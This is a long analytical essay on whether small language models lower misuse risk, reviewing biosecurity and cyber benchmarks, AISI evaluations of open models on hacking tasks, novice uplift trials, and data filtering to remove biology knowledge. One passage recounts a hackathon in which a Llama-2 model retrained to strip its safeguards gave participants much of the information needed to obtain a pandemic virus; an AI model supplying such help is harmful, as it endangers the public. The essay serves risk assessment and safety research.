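Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark from 4,157 multiple-choice questions written by experts, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that leads to the most dangerous information, is closely related to it or forms part of it, but not that information itself. The researchers removed anything their experts judged too sensitive.

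Li and colleagues withheld 122 sensitive biology questions from the public set and tested two models on them. Each model scored about as well on these as on the public questions. This suggests that a model's public score indicates how much it knows about the more dangerous material, though the check covers only biology.

The biology part of WMDP relies heavily on recall. Li and colleagues drew many of its questions from open-access papers that were probably also in the models' training data, and they warn that memorised facts may be over-represented. The cybersecurity part is more mixed, because about half of its questions (1,090 of 2,225) require the solver to interpret a function in a program, low-level machine code or captured network traffic. These questions include the material to be interpreted, so a model has to read it correctly as well as know the subject.

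But the usual scoring method makes this part a poor test of reasoning. The software takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model can't write out any steps. A small reasoning model that works through code over thousands of tokens would lose its main advantage, and its WMDP score could greatly understate its practical ability.

Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They do not conclude from a high score that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

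### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers something closer to what a person would need in the lab. Its 322 questions are about practical virology, mostly troubleshooting experiments, and many include images. The test covers methods with both legitimate and harmful uses but leaves out openly hazardous material. Hindustan Times reports that about three dozen leading experts, each answering a portion of the test, averaged about 22%.

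That score is low partly because of the marking. To get a question right, the solver has to select every correct statement and no others. The 2026 edition has 279 questions, each with four to ten statements. Suppose an expert judges each statement correctly 80% of the time. On a question with six statements, the chance of getting them all right is 0.8^6, or about 26%. At 90% accuracy per statement the chance is 53%, and at 70% it is 12%. Modest differences in knowledge therefore become large differences in score, and a small model could do very badly on the VCT while judging most statements correctly.

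Guessing also works much less often than on WMDP. Four statements allow 15 selections, not counting an empty one, so a random guess is right about 7% of the time, and ten statements allow 1,023.

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full VCT, the highest score of any model it had tested. Hindustan Times reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models. These higher scores may come from testing only the questions without images, as some developers do.

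The VCT mixes recall and reasoning more thoroughly than WMDP does. A model has to know how a technique normally behaves and then work out which explanations fit the experiment described. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test has 96 free-form questions that depend on knowledge only a handful of experts have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on it, and Beam, which has about half a trillion parameters, scored 37.9%. The two were closer on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, where GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and Beam scored 61%. Beam therefore trailed by much more on the rarest knowledge than on troubleshooting. This fits the argument from stored knowledge if GPT-5.5 is the larger model, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

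None of these tests requires a model to carry out an experiment or help a real person complete one. Trials with human participants test this more directly.

### Do biology scores fall faster with size?

If a lack of facts limits small models in biology but not in cyber work, biology scores should fall faster than cyber scores as models get smaller. No published study seems to have tested this properly, which would mean running models of several sizes from one family on both laboratory troubleshooting and hands-on hacking. WMDP is the closest comparison, because it covers both subjects in the same format.

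The table combines Li and colleagues' scores for three unmodified models with scores from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) for a much smaller one. A model that guessed would score 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct (Alibaba) | 0.5B | 51 | 37 | 34 |
| Zephyr-7B (Hugging Face) | 7B | 65.5 | 44.2 | 42.9 |
| Yi-34B (01.AI) | 34B | 76.3 | 54.4 | 45.8 |
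| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | undisclosed | 81.6 | 59.7 | 51.8 |

From the 34B model to the 0.5B model, scores fall by 25 points in biology, 17 in chemistry and 12 in cybersecurity. Biology appears to fall about twice as much as cybersecurity, as expected from the argument.

The pattern changes when the scores are adjusted for guessing. The 34B model scores 51 points above chance in biology but only 21 in cybersecurity, so its biology score has further to fall. The 0.5B model keeps about 51% of the 34B model's margin above chance in biology, 43% in cybersecurity and 41% in chemistry, so by this measure cybersecurity falls slightly faster than biology. From 34B to 7B, however, the cybersecurity margin shrinks less than the biology margin. The models also come from different developers, and their scores come from two separate studies. WMDP therefore does not clearly support the prediction, and its scoring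 method hides the reasoning skill that cyber work depends on.

Cybersecurity knowledge also depends somewhat on model size. *CyberCertBench* (2026) finds a strong positive correlation between open models' parameter counts and their accuracy on questions about professional security certifications. But the small models Qwen3 14B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B score about as well as Llama 3.1 405B. Small models have made little such progress on obscure facts. Certification material is probably easier to fit into a small model than a list of founding dates because it is standard and many websites explain it.

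The most recent tests of hazardous capabilities mostly involve larger models. Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models the same biology tests but did not sort the results by size. The smallest model with its size in its name is gpt-oss-120b, which is four times the upper limit for a small model. On the human-pathogen test, scores ranged only from 48.3% to 61%, and all 13 models beat SecureBio's 31% reference score for experts. On the 50 hacking challenges, the models solved between 6 and 31. Cyber ability varied far more than biology knowledge among these models, although the weakest model accounts for much of the range.

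Size also made little difference to biology scores among the very large models. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about three times as large, both scored 52% on the text-only questions of the 2026 VCT, and they scored 37.9% and 38.2% respectively on World-Class Biology. OpenAI reports that in 2025 SecureBio found that a version of gpt-oss-120b, given further training to make it dangerous, generally did better on biosecurity tasks than DeepSeek's R1-0528, which is more than five times larger. The further training and differences in browsing tools make that comparison less direct. Parameter count does not reliably rank models of more than a hundred billion parameters on biology tests. These results don't establish whether the same is true below 30 billion, where models have much less room for facts.

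The closest evidence for a 2026 model below 30 billion parameters comes from harmless subjects. VibeThinker-3B trailed DeepSeek V3.2 by more in graduate-level science than in contest programming, which fits the prediction, but the gap on the harder programming test was almost as large as in science. Contest programming is also only a rough stand-in for hacking.

### How far open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks

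*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, is the best-known comparison of open and closed models on hacking. It estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The estimate concerns very large models, though people sometimes use figures like these to argue that dangerous abilities will soon run on anyone's laptop.

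It tested two open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Reflection AI describes GLM-5.2 as larger than Reflection's 501B model, and V4 Pro is larger still. Both are far too large to run on one consumer machine in their original form.

AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from problems suited to a technically minded beginner to eight that usually require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

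The institute also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on simulated networks. The attack on one network takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro had matched a strong closed model on short tasks, but on these longer attacks it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest models of its time at cyber tasks.

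A similar gap could be larger for small models, since a short exploit resembles a contest problem much more than a 32-step attack does. AISI has fewer network results than short-task results, so it considers the network results weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a particular hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

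AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2023 the best models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks, which require less than a year of experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete expert-level ones. It also found that the best models outperform PhD-level experts on laboratory troubleshooting questions in biology. AISI warns against applying its estimate of the cyber lag, 4 to 7 months, to other capabilities, so it shouldn't be used for biology.

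The lag also varies with the test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a later evaluation by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

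Someone who wants help with hacking can use a larger model instead. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for either version of Opus. So limited skill in small models would mainly restrict people who need to keep everything on their own machine.

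## Is lack of knowledge what stops people from making biological weapons?

The claim that small models are safer because they know less should be strongest in biology, since planning a biological attack takes more hard-to-find facts than hacking or fraud does. *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of a downloadable model by the group of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group held a hackathon whose participants pretended to be planning an attack and put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B, one with its safeguards intact and one retrained to remove them. The version with safeguards usually refused, while the retrained version gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to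 obtain a pandemic virus.

The study had no comparison group that used only the internet. Much of the relevant science is public, so critics objected that the participants might have done as well with a search engine. The experiment showed what information people could get from a model without safeguards, but not how much the model helped them compared with the internet alone.

In a revised version of the paper, Esvelt's group replied that they were worried about future models, not Llama 2, and argued that a model can lower the barrier to entry by pulling together public information. The reply is fair about safeguards, because the hackathon did show that removing them changes what a model will output. But it doesn't measure uplift, and a prediction about future models needs its own evidence.

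RAND (2024) ran an exercise comparing teams that planned attacks with and without language models. It found that the models' output mostly resembled what was already on the internet and concluded that they did not substantially increase the risk from attack planning. RAND wanted any future test to include more models and researchers to make it more sensitive, so this exercise could have missed a modest effect.

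### Four accounts of the main barrier

People who interpret these results differently often disagree about what stops people from making biological weapons. Some think it is the difficulty of finding the facts. Others think the facts are available but people lack the judgement to choose among conflicting instructions and work out why an experiment failed. A third group points to a lack of manual skill in the laboratory, and a fourth to a lack of materials, equipment and the wish to do harm. Each account has different implications for the misuse risk of a model that reasons well but knows little.

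| Main barrier | What would help an attacker past it | Consequence for a small model that reasons well |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | A source that states them | Little help, unless somebody supplies the facts |
| Judgement | Advice fitted to a particular problem | Uncertain, because good advice takes both background knowledge and reasoning |
| Manual skill | Practice, demonstrations or a teacher | Little help, but large models would not help much either |
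| Materials and intent | Money, access and motive | Little help from a model of any size |

A model's small size is a safeguard in itself only if lack of knowledge is the main barrier. If the main barrier is manual skill or materials, small and large models are both fairly safe, and there is no reason to treat parameter count as a measure of risk.

The accounts can all be partly true, because an attacker has to get past every barrier. A simple way to combine them is to multiply the chances of success at each stage:

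P(success) = P(materials) × P(sound plan) × P(laboratory work)

Each factor is the chance of getting past that stage after succeeding at the earlier ones. If the chances are 50%, 20% and 10%, the overall chance is 1%. A model that doubles the chance of a sound plan doubles the overall chance, in this case to 2%, whatever the other two chances are. Other barriers therefore don't cancel the effect of better information, but they do keep the absolute increase small. If the chance of succeeding in the laboratory is close to zero, better information achieves almost nothing.

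### What 153 novices achieved in a laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site ran the largest published trial of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned each to one of two groups. Both groups could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific papers. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

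The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory without a teacher or a written protocol. The researchers told them only what each task should produce, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid, and the last was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Together they formed the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is naturally unable to replicate by itself, and Active Site says it is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each had come from.

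Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models doing anything from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site's success rates for the separate tasks look slightly higher for participants with models.

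| Task | Internet and models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82 | 78 |
| Growing human cells | 69 | 55 |
| Assembling DNA | 16 | 18 |
| Producing a virus | 18 | 12 |
| Measuring RNA | 10 | 7 |

After seeing these results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that language models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some positive effect was 85.5%. This unplanned analysis is weaker evidence than the planned one, but other measures also favored the group with language models. When the researchers split the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of that group than of the group without language models completed each step except the final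 step of DNA assembly. The group with language models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

The trial had too few successes to detect a modest effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while the experts and professional forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is still fairly good evidence against a very large effect. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's researchers, the result surprised most of the forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk.

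Success also seems to have depended a lot on the participant. Nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding with cells, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both virus production and DNA assembly. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about 3% of the group with models and 2% of the other group would have managed both. The observed rates were about 5% and 7%. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with a few able or persistent people doing well at everything, with or without a model.

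The trial did not test whether a lack of materials or intent stops people from making biological weapons. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, paid participants for their time, and did not ask them to join the tasks into one continuous process. They warn against concluding that any participant could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project independently.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

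The pattern across tasks fits the view that manual skill is the main barrier less well than the low success rates first suggest. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether the cells look healthy, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. In both groups, more than 80% failed at DNA assembly, which begins with a problem on paper.

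Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND looked more closely at that task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They reconstructed what had been done from the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Each participant had received 17 DNA fragments with their sequences. Before any laboratory work, participants had to decide which fragments to join to make each of two target molecules, and which method to use.

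According to the trial's original records, 60 of the participants with models requested materials for this task, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 made both molecules, so about four out of five people with the right materials failed in the lab. This suggests that a lack of practical skill stopped them.

However, many participants had requested several fragments, only some of which were the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right fragments with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. If all 12 successes came from them, the success rate for the laboratory stage was about 41%, not 21%.

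Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate, because people with a wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in general. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task, twice as many as did. So better planning might at most have doubled the success rate on this task, and more than half of the people with a good plan would still have failed at the bench.

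In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

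### Were the errors failures of knowledge or of reasoning?

If the models had failed because they lacked obscure facts, the trial would support the argument from stored knowledge, since small models know even fewer such facts. If they failed because they reasoned badly, the trial is less reassuring, because small models have quickly improved at reasoning.

Choosing the fragments looks mostly like a reasoning problem. The participants had the sequences, and the rules for joining DNA are in standard textbooks and on many websites. They still had to compare long strings of letters and apply the rules without mistakes. Software can verify the answer, as with the DNA design task in Reflection AI's tests, so developers could train a small model on such problems.

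Some errors probably came from missing knowledge. Hong and colleagues report that models often generated incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. A model that writes out a sequence from memory has to recall a long, exact string, which language models do poorly. Choosing a reagent may also depend on details of particular products that few pages describe.

Another cause was how people prompted the models. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the fragment problem partly because they expected a model to solve it when given enough context, and they found that mid-2025 models did much worse with poor prompts than 2026 models do. A novice who describes a problem vaguely or leaves out the sequences gets bad advice from a model that could have given good advice. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, and that people who used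 the models more did no better at growing cells.

Researchers could separate these causes by giving a model the same fragment problem twice, once as the participants phrased it and once with the sequences and relevant rules included. Improvement only with the added information would suggest that the model lacked knowledge, while a wrong answer both times would suggest a problem with reasoning. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that the 2025 models made, but newer models may know more as well as reason better, so this doesn't show which cause was responsible.

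On balance, weak reasoning and poor prompting explain the fragment errors better than a lack of rare facts does. Knowledge may matter more when someone needs help with a failed experiment. If their cells keep dying, a model must have learned or been given the likely causes before it can reason about which one fits.

### Novices working at a computer

Models of the same generation helped novices far more on tasks that involved no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for language models, collaborated on the study. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and with the internet alone. The other 47 had science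 or engineering backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long coding task under only one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

The researchers estimate that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is a factor of about 3.4. The effect is large on either measure, but the 4.16 seems to be a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The researchers describe the interval as an odds ratio, and the rounded percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.9.

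On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts working without models averaged 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, and experts scored 31%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The best model working alone scored 49.2% on that test, so the novices could have used the models more effectively.

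*Novice Uplift?*, a critical review of the study, argues that the multiplier obscures how low the scores remained. Novices with models still got more than four out of five answers wrong. It also notes that the study took place entirely on computers, and that the only task that directly tested capabilities with both civilian and military uses gave the noisiest results.

The all-or-nothing marking of some tests explains part of the low overall score. But the objection is still strong in another way, because a real project requires many correct decisions in a row. Suppose a novice with a model had to make five decisions, each as hard as a typical question on the virology test, and could not check any of them. With a 27.7% chance of getting each one right, the novice would get all five right about once in 600 attempts. The true chance would be higher, because a real project would include easier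 decisions and allow some second tries. Even so, test scores can improve a lot while the chance of completing a whole project remains very small, which may partly explain the weak result in the Active Site trial.

Hong and colleagues give another reason for the difference between the two studies. The experts who write the test questions have already picked out the relevant details and put them into technical language. A novice at a laboratory bench has to notice which details matter, describe them, and recognise a bad answer.

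### What happened when novices already had the key paper

One of the eight problem sets in the study by Zhang and colleagues bears directly on whether models help by supplying facts. It was a long virology design exercise, and every participant received the published paper on which it was based. Novices with the internet alone scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%, a difference too small to count as real. This was the only set on which models did not help. Zhang and colleagues think that having the paper meant participants had to understand a text rather than search for the right literature.

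If they are right, much of the benefit in the other tests came from the models' ability to find or recall the relevant science. This fits the view that missing facts are the main barrier, and suggests that a model with little stored knowledge would have helped less. But it also suggests that a novice with the right document may not need the model's knowledge, which weakens the claim that missing facts are hard to supply.

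The result is not very reliable. The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions to human participants, and some models refused to answer. They also did not give the models the paper, so participants had to describe it or let the model find its own sources.

Other evidence in the study suggests that the models helped with judgement. An automatic analysis found that major error corrections were 37 percentage points more common in written answers from people with models. The interval for this estimate is very wide, from about 6 to 67 points, so it is weak evidence on its own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that error correction may account for the gains better than explanations or information gathering do. But when asked what had helped most, 35% of participants named explanations of concepts, 25% named finding information, and only 12% named spotting mistakes.

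### Can a model put tacit knowledge into words?

People who doubt that models matter much for biological weapons usually point to tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge*, written for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentoring and includes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures depend on. If no text contains this know-how, a language model of any size cannot learn it from text. Accounts of past weapons programmes support this view, describing projects that took far longer, cost far more and achieved far less than their sponsors expected, often because the work depended on experienced teams and unpredictable organisms.

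In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published with RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the premise that this knowledge has to stay unspoken. They start from the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and also look at earlier attempts to write down in full how to produce infectious viruses. From these examples they identify "elements of success", the things a person needs to get right in a technical project. They argue that a model can put those elements into words and guide somebody through them.

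To test this, they held long conversations with three models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance on a difficult stage of reconstructing a virus, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The argument is much more persuasive about what can be written down than about what a reader can do with it. No novice followed the guidance in a laboratory, and the people judging the conversations already knew what a good answer looked like. In the explosives case, one determined person succeeded with chemistry, but we can infer little from this about how many others failed or how well the lesson applies to living organisms. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, similarly argues that the real test is what a person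 can do at the bench, including all the small decisions that a paper's methods section leaves out.

The Active Site trial, which began a few months after those 2024 models had been overtaken, gave novices stronger ones. The models' advice was often wrong, and completion of the core sequence did not improve. That counts against the claim that accurate guidance was already enough for most novices, though the trial measured average results rather than those of the most determined participants. Hooker and colleagues, some of them at the AI company Cohere, reviewed the wider literature. They describe the existing research as new, often speculative and limited in method, and think the evidence does not show an immediate risk from current models.

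### Different kinds of tacit knowledge

The disagreement is partly about what "tacit knowledge" covers. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio describe three kinds that earlier researchers distinguished. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, or has written down only in obscure places. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, such as muscle memory. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members coordinate their skills.

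Jia and colleagues think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days with supervision, or weeks without, to learn manual techniques such as measuring small volumes. Learning to follow a protocol without missing steps, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They regard this last kind of expert judgement as a real barrier, but object to treating it and basic technique as a single obstacle. They note that more than 130,000 people received degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in the United States in 2022, so basic skill is common.

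The trial gives some support to both sides. In eight weeks without a teacher, 55% of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, which fits the claim that people can learn basic skills, but only 12% produced the virus. The trial may have been too short to show what someone with a serious plan could do, since they could practise for much longer.

Technology was changing the importance of tacit knowledge before chatbots were available. Revill and Jefferson argued that advances in information and communications technology had partly eroded it, and the trial suggests one way this happens. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which text can only describe. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, goes further, saying language models can substitute for know-how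 that used to take decades of experience. The trial does not support such a strong claim for novices using 2025 models.

The distinction between kinds of tacit knowledge matters especially for small models. Weak tacit knowledge that somebody has written down in only a few places is a rare fact, so small models lose it first. If Brent and McKelvey are right that unwritten or rarely written know-how is what a model can usefully supply, larger models have an advantage. But basic technique appears in thousands of textbooks, videos and course notes, and a small model can retain facts that are repeated so often. If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest routes to harm need only basic skill, a small model's lack of stored knowledge would protect people less than it seems to.

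People can only learn manual skills by doing the work, and no model does that for them, so the need for these skills is no reason to prefer a small model to a large one.

### From large models to small ones

All of these studies used models that are, or probably are, much larger than a small model. The Active Site trial and the computer-based study mainly used the leading commercial models of 2025, whose sizes are undisclosed. Of the three models Brent and McKelvey used, only Llama 3.1 has a published size, 405 billion parameters. Any conclusion from these studies about a model with 3 or 30 billion parameters is therefore an inference.

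The oldest of these studies, a hackathon using Llama-2-70B, tested the model closest in size to a small one. Llama-2-70B has a little more than twice as many parameters as the upper limit for a small model. On Li's fitted line for factual knowledge, a typical 70B model scores about 54% and a typical 30B model about 48%. Models of the same size often differ by more than that, so a 30B model may know nearly as much as Llama-2-70B, and a 2026 model of that size would reason much better. However, the hackathon is also the only one of these studies without a comparison group using the internet, so it is evidence that a model near the small range can state information relevant to biological weapons, but not that the model gives people any advantage.

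The computer-based study suggests that much smaller models would lose more of their usefulness to novices. Its tests reward detailed knowledge of virology and molecular biology, and models did not help on the one set of problems for which novices already had the essential text. A 3B model that had never stored the relevant details would probably have given novices much less help on the other problems. The DNA fragment problem suggests the opposite, because the 2025 models often failed at it even though the participants had the sequences, and a much smaller model with the right training might do better.

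## Can a small model be taught one dangerous subject, or kept from learning it?

A small model can store a great deal about one subject, because limited storage restricts the breadth of its knowledge much more than the depth. Its knowledge of any one field therefore depends on the text its developer chose for training and on any training a user added later.

### How much room one field takes up

Take a harmless field, such as volcanology, and suppose that ten thousand research papers cover it. At 50,000 characters each, they come to 500 million characters. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before, so the papers contain about 5 × 10^8 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model needs

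5 × 10^8 ÷ 2 = 2.5 × 10^8 parameters

or 250 million, which is about 8% of a 3B model.

This counts every word, including phrasing that nobody needs to remember. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rough figure of 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, the facts in the same papers come to about 58 million bits and would fill only 1% of the model.

The estimate depends much more on how often each fact appears in training. The table applies Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements to the volcanology papers, including the twentyfold loss they found when most of the training text was about something else.

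| What the model stores | Appearances of each fact | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed | Share of a 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every character | 1,000 | 2 | 250 million | 8% |
| Every character | 100 | 1 | 500 million | 17% |
| Every character | 100, among much unrelated text | 0.05 | 10 billion | More than the whole model |
| Facts only | 1,000 | 2 | 29 million | 1% |
| Facts only | 100, among much unrelated text | 0.05 | 1.2 billion | 39% |

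The knowledge in a single field fits in a small model in every case but one. Repeating the text enough times in training is harder. At about four characters per token, the ten thousand papers come to 125 million tokens, so 1,000 passes through them would take 125 billion tokens.

Fewer passes would be enough for a field's central facts, which recur in hundreds of papers, but a detail that only one paper reports appears once per pass. Specialist training would probably also make the model forget some of its other knowledge, since Lu and colleagues' models overwrote many earlier facts when they learned new ones.

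### Further training in medicine

Developers often adapt a finished model to one field by training it on more text from that field. Medicine is a convenient test case because it has standard exams.

Teaching a very small model one subject has worked poorly. *MedLLM* (2026) describes further training of a 0.1-billion-parameter model on medical text. The model's perplexity on such text halved within 10,000 training steps and improved only slightly over the next 15,000. Yet it scored just 27.9% on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, where guessing would score 25%. The model had learned the style of medical writing but could recall almost none of the facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of that size can hold only about 25 megabytes, so its low score is weak evidence about how much a model thirty times larger could learn.

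Thorough specialist training can also take a great deal of text. According to *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Me-LLaMA's developers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 129 billion tokens of medical text. That is close to the 125 billion in the volcanology example, although the medical text was a varied collection rather than the same few papers repeated.

A model's general training text also affects what it knows about one field. In early experiments for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that 1.8B models trained on ordinary web pages did badly on medical and biological tests. They got reasonable scores from models of the same size by switching to a selection of educational web pages. *Biomed-Enriched* (2025) gave a 7B model further training on different selections of biomedical text, and the version trained on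 a French-enriched selection did best on a French medical exam.

None of these results shows how much a 3B or 7B model can learn about one field, or the cheapest way to teach it. Experiments that remove a subject give clearer answers, because researchers can train two models that are identical except that one isn't taught the subject.

### Training a 6.9B model without one subject

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from AISI and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, trained several 6.9B models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The only difference between the models was that some had documents about certain biology topics removed from their training text. These topics were a relatively harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

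The filter flagged every document that contained at least two entries from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that a small classifier rated harmless, which reduced the share removed there to 5%.

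Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, even in its most demanding version. But it discarded a lot of harmless text, because its list of terms included ordinary ones such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP's biology questions, but first had to deal with a flaw in the test, because many answers could be guessed without reading the question. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. The 0.5B Qwen model's 51% on these questions is therefore much less impressive than it looked beside a chance score of 25%.

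The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing them, leaving 868. They also made a second version of the test that did not display the options and instead compared how probable the model found each answer on its own. The table shows the results in percent, alongside scores on the broad exam MMLU and the average across MMLU and three other general tests.

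| Training text | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance when the options were shown. To check whether the filtered models were just unused to multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained both kinds of model on almost 99,000 harmless ones. Both improved by about two points on the biology test, so the gap remained.

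General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered MMLU scores by less than two points, and the weak filter barely lowered them. However, the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their check for side effects on related subjects, because both overlap with the filtered topics. The filtered models might therefore be much worse for a virology student, and this would not show in the general scores.

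The unfiltered model was also not very knowledgeable, because the researchers had trained it only until it scored 50% on the original biology test. The 8B version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 64.6% on the 868 questions, so the experiment removed a modest amount of knowledge. Filtering a much more knowledgeable model might have a larger effect or leave more knowledge behind.

### Ignorance as a choice

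In the same research, Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 52.4% on the 868 questions, above the unfiltered 6.9B model and far above the filtered ones. When the answer options were hidden, it scored about the same as the unfiltered model and roughly ten points above the filtered ones. The smallest model therefore knew at least as much about the subject as models with 70% more parameters, because Google had trained it on different and far more text.

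This weakens the link between parameter count and safety in both directions. A developer who wants a model without a particular kind of knowledge can remove it from a larger model and keep the rest, whereas making the model smaller removes rare facts from every field. A small model can also know a good deal about a subject that its developer didn't want to leave out.

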